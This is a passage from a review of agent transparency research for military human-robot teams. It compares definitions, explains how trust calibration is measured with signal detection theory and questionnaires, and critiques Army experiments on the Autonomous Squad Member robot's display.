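Definitions differ most on whether transparency is a property of the interface or of the operator. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is a property of the design, which the designer controls. Whether people become aware of the situation also depends on the timing of the information, the sensory channel, their attention and the demands of the task. Bhaskara identifies transparency with the operator's awareness, so two soldiers looking at the same screen could have different amounts of it. The definition from Endsley, Bolte and Jones falls between these positions because it concerns how understandable a system is, which depends on the user. For example, a tired corporal may not understand a display that an engineer finds clear.

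Experimenters who vary the display and measure understanding separately can tell whether a display lacked the necessary information or contained it but was not read.

Definitions also differ on whether only the operator needs to understand the agent or each needs to understand the other. Christoffersen and Woods want the operator to see the machine and be able to redirect it. Lyons and Havig speak of shared awareness and shared intent. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, want people and agents to understand one another's capabilities, limits, inputs, outputs and contexts, much as in the 2018 revision of SAT. Under a two-way definition, researchers would have to test the agent's understanding as well as give the operator a questionnaire. For example, they could check whether the agent has correctly registered that the operator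 has stopped watching the northern camera.

Researchers disagree about when operators should get transparency information. The National Academies report that some expect learning systems to change faster than operators can revise their mental models, which makes real-time displays more important. Others, including Miller (2021), expect soldiers to be too busy to evaluate an AI system during a mission, so they think transparency has to come from training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. Which side is right probably depends on the agent. A briefing is enough if the agent will behave as it did in training, but the operator can't learn from it that the agent has missed that morning's weather report.

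The definitions also differ on displays that give information only on request. Information one click away counts as transparency under definitions that only require the interface to make understanding possible, but if transparency is a state of the operator, that information doesn't count until the operator clicks. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied displays that let people controlling uncrewed vehicles choose their own transparency level. They found that greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it for them.

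### Scoring one display

Suppose a boat has stopped near a naval base and an agent recommends sending drone 2 to inspect it. Three pairs of bars compare drone 2 with the runner-up, drone 5, on arrival time, fuel left on return and camera quality. Drone 2 would arrive four minutes sooner, but it would return with less fuel and has a slightly worse camera. The operator can accept or reject the recommendation.

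| Definition | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SAT model | High | The display gives the proposed action, the factors behind it and the predicted arrival and fuel. It omits uncertainty. |
| Lyons | Partial | It covers the task and some of the analysis, but not the weather, the division of labour or the operator's state. |
| Christoffersen and Woods | Partial | The operator can see the plan but can't adjust it. |
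| Ecological interface design | Low | The bars give the agent's results, not the relation between fuel, wind and distance that limits each drone. |
| National Academies | Fairly high | The operator can predict the outcome before deciding, but can't tell whether the agent is near the limits of its competence. |
| Verhagen | Transparent, but only partly explainable | The agent discloses the comparison without stating that arrival time decided it. |
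| Seeing-through, as in MCAS | Very low | The display draws attention to the automation. |
| Bhaskara | None yet | Someone would have to find out what the operator understood. |

Small changes to the display would move these scores in different directions. Adding the sentence "Drone 2 chosen because the boat may leave within ten minutes" would make the agent more explainable in Verhagen's sense but would not improve the display as an ecological design. Replacing the bars with range rings would improve the ecological design but remove much of the Level 2 information that SAT requires. A slider that let the operator give fuel more weight, and then recalculated the plan, would mainly improve directability. Three research teams could each make one of these changes and report that they had "increased transparency", even though each had tested a different property.

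### What experiments on "transparency" vary

Lyons describes three experiments, all from before the Army published its model, that each tested a different idea of transparency. Kim and Hinds used the word for understanding why a robot had behaved unexpectedly, and found that transparency had a greater effect on whom people blamed when the robot was more autonomous. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told people how reliable a system was, which helped them calibrate their trust. Dzindolet and colleagues told people why an aid that looked for targets in woodland scenes might fail, which helped their trust recover faster after the aid made errors. None of these experiments shows whether a soldier who sees an agent's current plan will judge that plan more accurately.

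In their two convoy experiments, Wright and colleagues used "transparency" only for how much of its reasoning RoboLeader gave, which they varied within each experiment. They also varied route information between the experiments. Participants in one knew only about the current route, while those in the other also knew about the proposed alternative. A researcher in the ecological tradition might be more interested in this extra route information, because it lets an operator compare the roads without relying on the agent's account of them.

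The benefits of transparency also depend on the type of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found the expected benefits for automation of individual plant components, but failed to replicate them when the automation took over whole procedures. An autonomous teammate is more like automation of whole procedures than automation of individual components.

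Averaging results across such studies can therefore mislead. Suppose that showing an agent's reasons raises the rate of correct decisions by 3 percentage points, showing a reliability figure has no effect, and showing range rings raises the rate by 24 points. The average benefit of "transparency" is 9 points, so a designer who relied on it would expect too much from the first two displays and too little from the third. The National Academies concluded that the information in transparency studies varies widely and that researchers still need to learn which kinds are most valuable in real time.

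A more informative study would report each item on the screen, when it appeared, and whether participants looked at it and understood it. Readers could then sort the results under whichever definition they prefer. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compare four models by what information they disclose and how and when they disclose it. Li and colleagues similarly classify messages by content, sensory channel, and whether they concern an immediate action, a short-term plan or a long-term goal.

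Skraaning and colleagues would also add a baseline condition with no transparency display to tests of SAT. Without it, an experiment that compares two levels of transparency can show that the additional information in the fuller display helped, but not that the simpler display was better than none.

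## How trust calibration and reliance are measured

Researchers who compare displays usually start by counting how often operators accept correct and incorrect recommendations. Questionnaires, eye trackers and timers mostly help explain why operators made those decisions.

### The table of outcomes

In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues match use, misuse and disuse with the corresponding terms for trust and signal detection, and add a fifth outcome:

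| Agent | Operator | Use | Trust | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Right | Overrides or wrongly adjusts the plan | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects the plan | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides, but chooses another bad plan | Error | Error | Error |

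"False acceptance" is a clearer name than "false alarm", which here means that the operator accepted wrong advice, not that the agent raised an alarm.

The last row covers an operator who rejects a route into an ambush and then picks a road with a collapsed bridge. Many experiments cannot produce this outcome because they offer only two plans, one of which is right, so anyone who rejects the wrong plan automatically gets the right one. These experiments test whether operators can recognize bad advice, but not whether they can find a better plan themselves.

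A single decision cannot show whether an operator's trust is calibrated. An operator who accepts all of the agent's advice will appear to have calibrated trust whenever the agent is right. To distinguish this operator from one who judges each case, researchers need to observe many decisions, including some where the advice is wrong.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It needs two rates:

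- **Hit rate (H):** the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts.
- **False acceptance rate (F):** the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, which is one minus the correct rejection rate.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an overall impression of how good it is. Right recommendations look better on average, but some wrong ones look good and some right ones look bad. The impressions of right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves, which have equal width in the simplest version of the theory. The operator accepts any recommendation whose impression is above some threshold.

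Researchers use the function z to convert the two rates into positions on the curves. If a share p of the area under a standard bell curve lies below a point, z(p) is that point's position relative to the mean, in standard deviations. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Call the distance between the centres of the two curves d′, and measure the threshold c from the point halfway between them. The right recommendations then centre on d′/2 and the wrong ones on −d′/2, which gives

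z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives sensitivity, and adding them gives response bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and operators judge them with one of two displays. The figures are invented:

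| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| H | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| d′ | 1.15 − (−0.25) = 1.40 | 1.64 − (−0.13) = 1.77 |
| c | −½(1.15 − 0.25) = −0.45 | −½(1.64 − 0.13) = −0.76 |

Operators using display B are more accurate than those using display A and better at telling good advice from bad (higher sensitivity), but they catch fewer of the agent's errors because they accept recommendations more readily. If they had kept display A's threshold of −0.45, they would have accepted about 73 of the right recommendations and rejected about 13 of the wrong ones, both more than operators using display A.

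### When a lean towards accepting is a mistake

Whether display B's operators are too accepting depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let β be the odds that advice is wrong multiplied by the relative cost of accepting wrong advice, compared with rejecting right advice. An operator should accept only when the recommendation's appearance favours "right" over "wrong" by a factor of more than β. With equal-width bell curves, an impression at position x favours "right" by a factor of e^(xd′). Setting this equal to β gives the best threshold:

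c = ln(β)/d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the general version, in which the loss from a mistake is the payoff for a right response minus the payoff for a wrong one.

If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 20/80, or 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39. The best threshold with display B is −1.39/1.77, or −0.78, and operators using it are almost exactly at that threshold, at −0.76. With display A the best threshold is −0.99, so operators at −0.45 reject too often. A strong lean towards accepting is good judgement in this case because the agent is usually right.

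Suppose instead that accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, perhaps because a bad route leads into an ambush while refusing a good one only wastes time. Then β is 0.25 × 4 = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 0 with either display, so display B's operators are now much too accepting.

Even so, display B does slightly better. If each rejected good recommendation counts as one penalty point and each false acceptance as four, display A's penalty is 10 + (4 × 8) = 42 and display B's is 4 + (4 × 9) = 40. Display A has the lower penalty only when a false acceptance counts more than six times as much as a rejected good recommendation. Moving display B's operators to a threshold of 0 would reduce the penalty more than switching displays does. They would catch about 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly reject about 15 good recommendations, for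 a penalty of about 30.

Training might move the threshold, but Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) report in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people do not easily adapt it to the payoffs. The display may add to the problem if the graphics that help operators judge a plan also make the agent look more convincing.

An experiment on this has to penalise accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice unequally. In their 2025 work on adjustable displays, Tatasciore and colleagues reduced participants' bonuses more for mistakes on missions marked as high risk. Under the instructions, however, the larger penalty applied to any wrong choice of vehicle, whichever of the two mistakes led to it. If both penalties rise by the same factor, β does not change, and an operator who aims for the largest bonus has no reason to become more sceptical.

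### Reliance and compliance

Accepting advice is only one way to depend on an agent. Chen and colleagues cite Meyer and colleagues, who distinguish two responses to a warning device. Compliance is acting when the warning sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions when it is silent. A driver complies with a mine detector by braking when it beeps and relies on it by driving at full speed while it is quiet. False alarms give the driver a reason to comply less, and missed mines a reason to rely less.

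Chen and colleagues adapt the terms "reliance" and "compliance" to agents that give advice. Reliance depends on how many sources the operator consults, and compliance on whether the operator follows the agent's plan. An operator who looks only at the agent's display but rejects most of its plans shows high reliance and low compliance. Reliance is low and compliance is high when the operator reads the intelligence reports and then accepts the plan.

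The acceptance counts behind H and F measure only compliance in this sense. An operator who checks three reports before accepting a correct recommendation scores a hit, and so does one who accepts it without looking. Many papers still call the acceptance rate "reliance", so a reader has to check what the researchers counted.

### Trust questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as a latent variable, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people report, what they do or how their bodies respond. The most widely used questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust, and researchers normally reverse those scores before combining all 12.

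That single total can be the same for people who report different levels of trust and distrust. A person who answers 4 to everything averages 4.0, and so does a person who averages 5 on the trust statements and 5.4 on the distrust statements, although the second person reported more of both. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six Army studies and found two related factors instead of one. They recommend scoring trust and distrust separately. The finding doesn't settle whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, because the distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones and come first, and people may simply answer such statements differently.

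Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the questionnaire's original form skews towards positive ratings, so a score above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing scores between two displays is safer because the skew should affect both. Rewording the statements is risky because altering a validated questionnaire can easily undo the validation, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025).

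An operator cannot stop to rate 12 statements after every decision. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a three-statement version for repeated use. In its tests, scores on both the 3- and 12-statement versions predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI system. However, the tests of the 12-statement version used written scenarios, and it is easier to intend to follow an imaginary system's advice than to follow real advice under pressure.

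Even an accurate trust questionnaire does not measure calibration by itself. If operators rate their trust in an agent at 5 out of 7 and the agent is right 75% of the time, a researcher cannot tell whether they trust it too much or too little, because the two numbers have no common unit. A higher score with a new display is an improvement only if operators previously trusted the agent too little. Schaefer's scale comes closer by asking what percentage of the time a robot will behave in various desired ways, but researchers can use the answers to assess calibration only if they have also measured those behaviours.

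Beliefs and actions can also differ. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Nor can trust be safely inferred from reliance. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine when only one of them considers it trustworthy.

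### Finding out what operators noticed

Awareness probes are questions about the situation that researchers ask during a simulation. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) used eight probes, including questions about which of the robot's resources were in good condition and why a resource had fallen. Participants answered each probe 18 times.

It is difficult to choose fair questions when groups see different displays. In a study by Boyce and colleagues, one of the three groups had a display without hazard zones, yet some probes were about those zones, so the correct answer for that group would have been "I don't know". The researchers considered this unfair and left those probes out when they compared all three groups. Keeping them would have made the fuller displays look better merely because that group lacked the answers. The remaining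 probes covered only information that every group could see, so they could not directly test whether people understood the extra information.

A better probe would ask about something that every operator needs to know and could work out from any of the displays, such as whether the robot will have enough battery to get back. A good on-screen projection should help operators answer faster or more accurately, but those with a simpler display could still estimate the answer.

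Probes also change what they measure, because a participant who has been asked three times about hazard zones knows to watch them. An operator who remembers little but knows exactly where to look can also score too low on a probe that requires an answer from memory.

Eye tracking can show, without interrupting the task, whether an operator looked at the agent's reasons before accepting its plan. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, physiological measures of this kind usually need special hardware. They are also hard to interpret. A short glance at a graph may mean that the operator understood it at once, trusted the agent too much to study it, or ran out of time.

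A cheaper method is to cover each panel until the participant clicks on it, which records what they chose to read. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest both methods for studying how people learn to use a transparent display. However, uncovering panels takes effort, so participants may read less than they would on an open screen.

### Decision time and workload

People usually decide faster with a system they trust than with one they distrust, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. A fast decision may therefore be a sign of complacency, but it may equally come from a clear display that lets the operator check a plan quickly, so decision time is informative only alongside accuracy.

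Average decision time also depends on which decisions are included. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured decision time on correct decisions only. Under that rule, display B in the invented example would have 87 timed decisions, 76 of them acceptances of correct advice. The average would leave out all nine false acceptances, where haste matters most. Separate times for the four main outcomes would show whether operators accepted bad advice quickly or after studying it.

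Deadlines can also distort the counts. In the same experiment, a participant who did not answer within 25 seconds was scored as incorrect, so a slow operator could appear to reject correct advice and accept wrong advice without having done either.

On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, people rate each of the six scales from 0 to 100. They then compare the scales in pairs, choosing each time the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the weights add up to 15. The final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. For example:

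| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **960** |

The workload score is 960/15, or 64. A simple average of the six ratings would be 48, so weighted and unweighted scores are not comparable.

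The NASA-TLX measures how hard a task felt, usually after it has ended. An operator who had twenty quiet minutes and one frantic one may give a moderate score, even after missing an ambush in the frantic minute. In their first 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues mixed simple and detailed displays within one block and gave the questionnaire at the end, so the score could not separate the two displays. In the second, they asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, which can track changes between missions but cannot distinguish, say, time pressure from frustration.

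### What a test of calibration needs

An experiment with one agent of fixed reliability can show only part of calibration. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the typical test varies a system's trustworthiness and measures how much people rely on it. The paper adds that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although they are different concepts. Testing both requires a measure of trust as well as acceptance counts.

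A reasonable minimum is two displays and two agents, with one agent clearly more reliable than the other. Researchers can then check whether the gap in trust between the agents widens as the SAT model predicts. Signal detection theory predicts how far behaviour should shift. For operators with a d′ of 1.77 and equal costs, the best threshold is about −0.23 when the agent is right 60% of the time and −1.24 when it is right 90% of the time. Operators who accept both agents' advice equally readily have not adjusted to the difference in reliability.

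The experiment also needs enough wrong recommendations, and an accurate agent makes few. With 20, a single decision changes an operator's correct rejection rate by five percentage points, so the difference between 12 and 11 in the invented example would be meaningless for a single operator. With two, as in each convoy mission, the rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Testing more people makes the group average more precise but does not fix a further problem with d′.

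That problem arises when someone accepts or rejects every wrong recommendation, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) used a common fix, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. Suppose an operator accepts 90% of right advice and rejects all wrong advice. With 20 trials of wrong advice, F becomes 0.025 and d′ is 3.24. With five, F becomes 0.1 and d′ is 2.56. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, but the difference in d′ is nearly twice that between displays A and B. This affects comparisons between conditions with different numbers of errors. Each half of the 2024 experiment, for example, had 20 wrong recommendations with lower stated confidence and five with higher confidence.

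To observe more errors, an experiment needs either more trials or a less reliable agent. An agent that is right 98% of the time would have to make 1,000 recommendations to produce 20 errors. Tatasciore and colleagues used 75% reliability, which gave them 25 errors per 100 missions while staying above 70%, the level at which people become more likely to rely on automation. Operators may check a much more reliable agent less, so a display that helps at 75% still needs to be tested at higher reliability.

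Finally, the threshold and d′ should be considered separately, because operators can learn that one agent is better than another and adjust their threshold perfectly, yet still be unable to tell which individual recommendations are wrong.

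## Showing a ground robot's state to a soldier: the Autonomous Squad Member

A soldier on patrol can give little attention to a screen. The Army Research Laboratory worked on this problem with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and navigates to a rally point on its own. Boyce and colleagues open their report with an imagined soldier who wears a small display on body armour. The display flashes, and the soldier sees that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge shelters another path, so the squad takes the second one.

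The laboratory tested displays for the robot in three simulation experiments. Participants watched the robot but had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the results are mostly their answers to questions and their trust ratings.

### From the robot's reasoning to a row of icons

The robot's software first turns sensor data into an organised description of the scene. A planning framework called Goal Driven Autonomy then works out states (where the robot is and where it should end up), actions that could take it there, and events that call for an adjustment, such as the start of a firefight. According to Chen and colleagues, the events go to a "transparency module", which prepares information for the soldier.

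The robot also has competing "motivators", such as saving time and conserving resources. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes how the software ranks these using the surroundings, the results of past actions, the remaining resources and its estimate of what the squad is doing. The software then chooses an action, such as seeking cover or going around an obstacle, and predicts how it will affect the robot's resources. This gave the designers something to show at each level of the SAT model: the chosen action, the top motivator and the predicted effect on resources.

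Their plans in 2014 were more elaborate. At Level 1, the soldier would see the robot's progress through its task list and could check that it had understood its orders. Level 2 would show icons on a satellite map, including some for information the robot lacked. A blue phone mast, for instance, would mean that the robot needed to know more about signal strength. Level 3 would use "trendicons", which combine several quantities in one symbol. A triangle might point up or down to show whether a quantity was rising or falling, while its colour showed the robot's overall condition.

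The displays in the experiments were simpler. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, explain that the laboratory had to simplify them for inexperienced university participants. The design also changed considerably after the first experiment:

| Level | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Four status icons: perception, battery, mechanical condition, communications | An icon for the current goal or action, plus resource levels and what the robot takes the squad to be doing |
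| **2** | Zones on the map that help or hinder the robot | An icon for the top motivator |
| **3** | A second set of status icons for the expected condition at the end of the route | An icon for the predicted outcome, with red squares for the resources it will use |

Cha and colleagues describe the later version as a pictorial narrative of what the robot is doing, why, and what will happen next. The row might show an arrow around an obstacle, a clock, and a battery with one red square beside it. A soldier could read this as the robot going around the obstacle to save time, though this uses one unit of battery. The designers called the display an "at-a-glance" module.

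The row doesn't show how strongly the robot prefers one motivator to another. The clock icon looks the same whether time narrowly outranked battery life or mattered ten times as much. A soldier who knows that the squad is about to rest for an hour can see that time is the wrong priority, but can't tell how different the robot's plan would be without it. Cha and colleagues recognise the omission as a weakness and suggest letting users call up the underlying logic.

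### Pictures, map overlays and colour

Pictograms save reading time if people recognise them. Chen and colleagues took guidance from research by Dowse and colleagues on pictures that explain the side effects of HIV drugs to people with limited literacy. The successful pictures were simple, had a clear focus and drew on familiar experiences. It is easy to draw a low battery this way, but hard to draw "preserving mechanical integrity", one of the robot's reasons for acting. Soldiers would have to learn what that icon meant and might forget it under fire.

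Chen and colleagues cite Kilgore and Voshell, two designers of displays for uncrewed vehicles, who found that lines on a map are useful for showing constraints with a location, such as no-fly zones and impassable ground, but less useful for abstract ones. The squad robot's display fits this finding, since it shows rough terrain on the map and the motivator in a separate panel.

People notice colour and size before they deliberately look at an object, so both are useful on a display that a soldier can only glance at. However, participants in the first experiment had to learn what the colours meant. A red battery icon meant low charge, a red shelling zone meant possible enemy fire, and a green shelling zone meant that friendly units might provide supporting fire. A soldier who remembered only that green is good could mistake a green shelling zone for one with no shelling.

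All participants had to pass a colour vision test, so the experiment could not show how well a colour-blind soldier would manage. One of the 13 display principles that Cha and colleagues reproduce from a human factors textbook is to give the same information in two ways, as a traffic light does with colour and position. The designers could easily have done this with the zones' borders, which were made of triangles or circles. The shapes meant nothing in particular, according to Boyce and colleagues, but triangles could have been used to mark hazards and circles to mark help.

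The squad robot's module uses a separate icon for each fact, which takes more space than combining facts in one icon but is faster to read. Chen and colleagues discuss a different approach, DICON, which combines five kinds of evidence about trust and risk in one icon. They warn that DICON has too many combinations to remember and that two icons with different meanings can look nearly identical.

### Techniques for other vehicles

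The laboratory's reports of 2014 and 2019 also collect ways of displaying an agent's plans and limits from other projects. Several could be adapted for a squad robot:

- **Size and opacity:** the larger icons for early arrivals and fainter ones for unsuitable vehicles come from Kilgore and Voshell. With both, an operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.
- **Fuel blocks:** a grid of squares represents a full tank, with a different colour for the fuel that each plan needs and grey for the reserve. If a new plan would take fuel below the required refuelling line, the squares past the line turn red.
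- **Reach on the map:** in a display by Fuchs and colleagues for drone swarms, dark shading marks ground that a drone has covered and light shading marks ground that it will cover. Ground beyond the range of its battery stays unshaded.
- **Lost contact:** a red X marks where the operator lost contact with a vehicle, and a dashed line shows where it was programmed to go if that happened.
- **Priorities as paint:** Shaikh and Goodrich let users mix red for "quickly", green for "stealthily" and blue for "safely" to set a robot's route. In a preference study, users found this palette easier and more appealing than sliders, a colour prism or drawing the route themselves.

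The paint palette would address the squad robot's missing priorities, because the mixture shows how much each priority counts and lets the user change it. Using the palette would take two free hands and some time, so it is probably best suited to planning before a patrol.

Icon size ranks the vehicles but does not show how long any of them will take. Vehicles due in four and five minutes could look the same as vehicles due in 40 and 50, even though the longer times might make the plan useless.

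The techniques also conflict. Fading means "unsuitable" in Kilgore and Voshell's design but "uncertain" on the squad robot's display and in the IMPACT interface for base defence. The 2014 report suggested the reverse, with greater opacity showing greater uncertainty. A soldier switching between systems could reject a suitable vehicle because its icon was faint. The laboratory's own designs did not fully meet another of the 13 principles, consistency across displays.

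### The first experiment: three groups of fifteen

Boyce and colleagues randomly assigned 45 college students to one of three displays. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the map zones that explained its condition, and the third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. After about 45 minutes of training, participants watched a vehicle icon follow a fixed path through six scenarios and answered questions about it.

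| | Status only | Status and reasoning | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, four questions that all groups could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before (maximum 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after (maximum 77) | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

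Only the fuller displays showed why resources had fallen. Results on the four questions that every group had the information to answer give little sign of a wider benefit. A combined test of those questions found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but no comparison between two groups was significant. The pattern was also mixed, with the status-only group scoring highest on identifying which resources were currently green and the middle group on identifying which had last fallen. Workload and usability did not differ significantly.

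The trust result is weaker than later summaries suggest. Trust rose only in the middle group, by 3.5 points, and the change in trust differed just significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045). Again, no pair of groups differed significantly. Participants also completed Schaefer's scale for trust in robots before and after the task, and it showed no such effect (p = 0.68). The groups had also differed by up to 6.9 points before they watched the robot, about twice the middle group's gain.

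Cha and colleagues report that people who saw the robot's status and reasoning trusted it more than people who also saw the third level, its projections and uncertainty. The two groups differed by 0.6 points on the questionnaire with the significant result. That difference is far too small to support Cha and colleagues' suggestion that projections and uncertainty cancelled out the benefit of giving reasons.

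Boyce and colleagues asked participants which parts of the display they had used or found useful. In the middle group, 11 of 15 named the map zones and five named the status icons. In the group with all three levels, 12 named the status icons, three named the map zones and none named the projections. The participants with the most information apparently relied on the simplest part of it. Some may have ignored the projected status icons because they looked much like the current ones and could be confused with them.

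Boyce and colleagues consider the experiment better suited as a pilot study because it was so small. With 15 people per group, a comparison of two groups has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. So although the experiment found no difference in workload, the extra information may still have increased it.

### The second experiment: outcomes helped

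The next experiment was stronger. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used all four versions of the new display, in varying order, so the researchers could compare the same person across versions. The versions showed Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels, or all three levels with uncertainty.

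Participants predicted the robot's future state better with all three levels than with Level 1 alone or Levels 1 and 2. They also understood its reasons better with all three levels than with Levels 1 and 2. Trust followed a similar pattern, and workload did not differ between the displays. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) reports much the same findings, but Cha and colleagues cite both papers for the same second-year experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent results.

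The display had modest effects, accounting for about 6% to 7% of the variation in awareness scores (η² = 0.061 and 0.066) and about 10% of the variation in trust (η² = 0.097). People can also be expected to predict a robot's battery level better when the screen includes a forecast of it.

It is harder to explain why the fuller display led to a better understanding of the robot's reasons, because both displays had the same motivator icon and the fuller one added only outcomes. Perhaps seeing an outcome makes the reason easier to interpret. A clock icon is vague on its own, but a clock beside a battery with two red squares suggests that the robot is using power to save time. The experiment did not test this explanation.

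Adding uncertainty information to the display brought no further benefit. Trust and awareness were no longer significantly higher than with the simpler displays, and Cha and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains seemed to disappear. But the small drop in trust from the three-level display was not significant either. The data are compatible with the added information doing slight harm or none.

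### The third experiment: a robot that misread the squad

In the first two experiments, the researchers varied the display but not the robot's reliability. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied both. Participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. In the unreliable condition, the robot sometimes misinterpreted the soldiers' actions. For example, when they dropped to the ground to crawl under an obstacle, it might classify this as taking cover from enemy fire and begin evasive movements instead of going around the obstacle.

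Both displays gave the robot's action, reason and expected outcome. The more transparent one added a second row of icons showing the logic behind each, such as "squad lying down" or "loud noises". Because both displays covered all three original SAT levels, comparing them provides little evidence about whether those levels were worth including.

Neither the extra row nor the robot's reliability affected target detection, workload or awareness. Cha and colleagues think this was mainly because the task took very little effort. But according to the U.S. Army, participants trusted the unreliable robot less and rated it as less likable, intelligent and safe. The extra information raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

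After seeing an error, participants continued to rate the robot as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes, although their ratings slowly recovered. These ratings may still be well calibrated, because a sensible observer's ratings would also recover slowly and stay below those for a robot that had never failed. For example, a simple statistical estimate of reliability divides the number of successes plus one by the number of events plus two. A robot that gets nine of ten events right scores 10/12, or 83%. After ten more events without an error it scores 20/22, or 91%, while a robot with 20 successes out of 20 scores 21/22, or 95%.

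Participants' confidence in their assessments of the robot stayed low for the rest of the experiment. In the field, low confidence might make a soldier check the robot more carefully, or give up on judging it and let it carry on. Wright and colleagues could not tell which would happen because participants could not intervene.

### What watching a robot can show

Monitoring experiments are a reasonable way to test whether people notice and understand icons. They can reveal a confusing symbol, or a panel that nobody uses, before anyone builds a robot that relies on the display. If participants also have a second task, such as looking for threats, the experiments can show whether the display distracts them from it.

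The squad robot experiments are much less informative about trust. A participant who gives the robot a high rating faces no consequences if it then drives into a minefield. Without decisions from participants, researchers also cannot calculate hit or correct rejection rates, so they cannot tell whether higher ratings would lead to better or worse use of the robot. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) reports that greater transparency improved trust calibration, and discusses the squad robot together with IMPACT. Participants in IMPACT accepted or rejected plans, so the claim can be tested for that system, but the squad robot experiments provide no comparable evidence.

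The Army laboratory's release, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent*, similarly says the squad robot studies showed better "task performance". In the 2015 study, performance meant answering questions about the display, which doesn't show whether a soldier would stop the robot from leading the squad the wrong way.

Passive tasks may also hide differences between people. Boyce and colleagues cite a study by Oron-Gilad and colleagues of displays for soldiers on foot, in which video game experience was related to performance on an active task but not on a passive one. A display that seems to suit everyone in a test where they only watch a robot might therefore not suit some of the people who have to direct it.

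The 2015 experiment was also unlike the patrol its report describes. Participants sat at a computer while a researcher watched them by camera in case they fell asleep. A soldier with a chest-mounted screen has to look away from the tree line to read it, and can't read it at all when lying face down. A headset would avoid both problems but could put icons in front of something the soldier needs to see. Either display might change which icons are worth including, since each icon takes more effort to read than it does on a desktop monitor.

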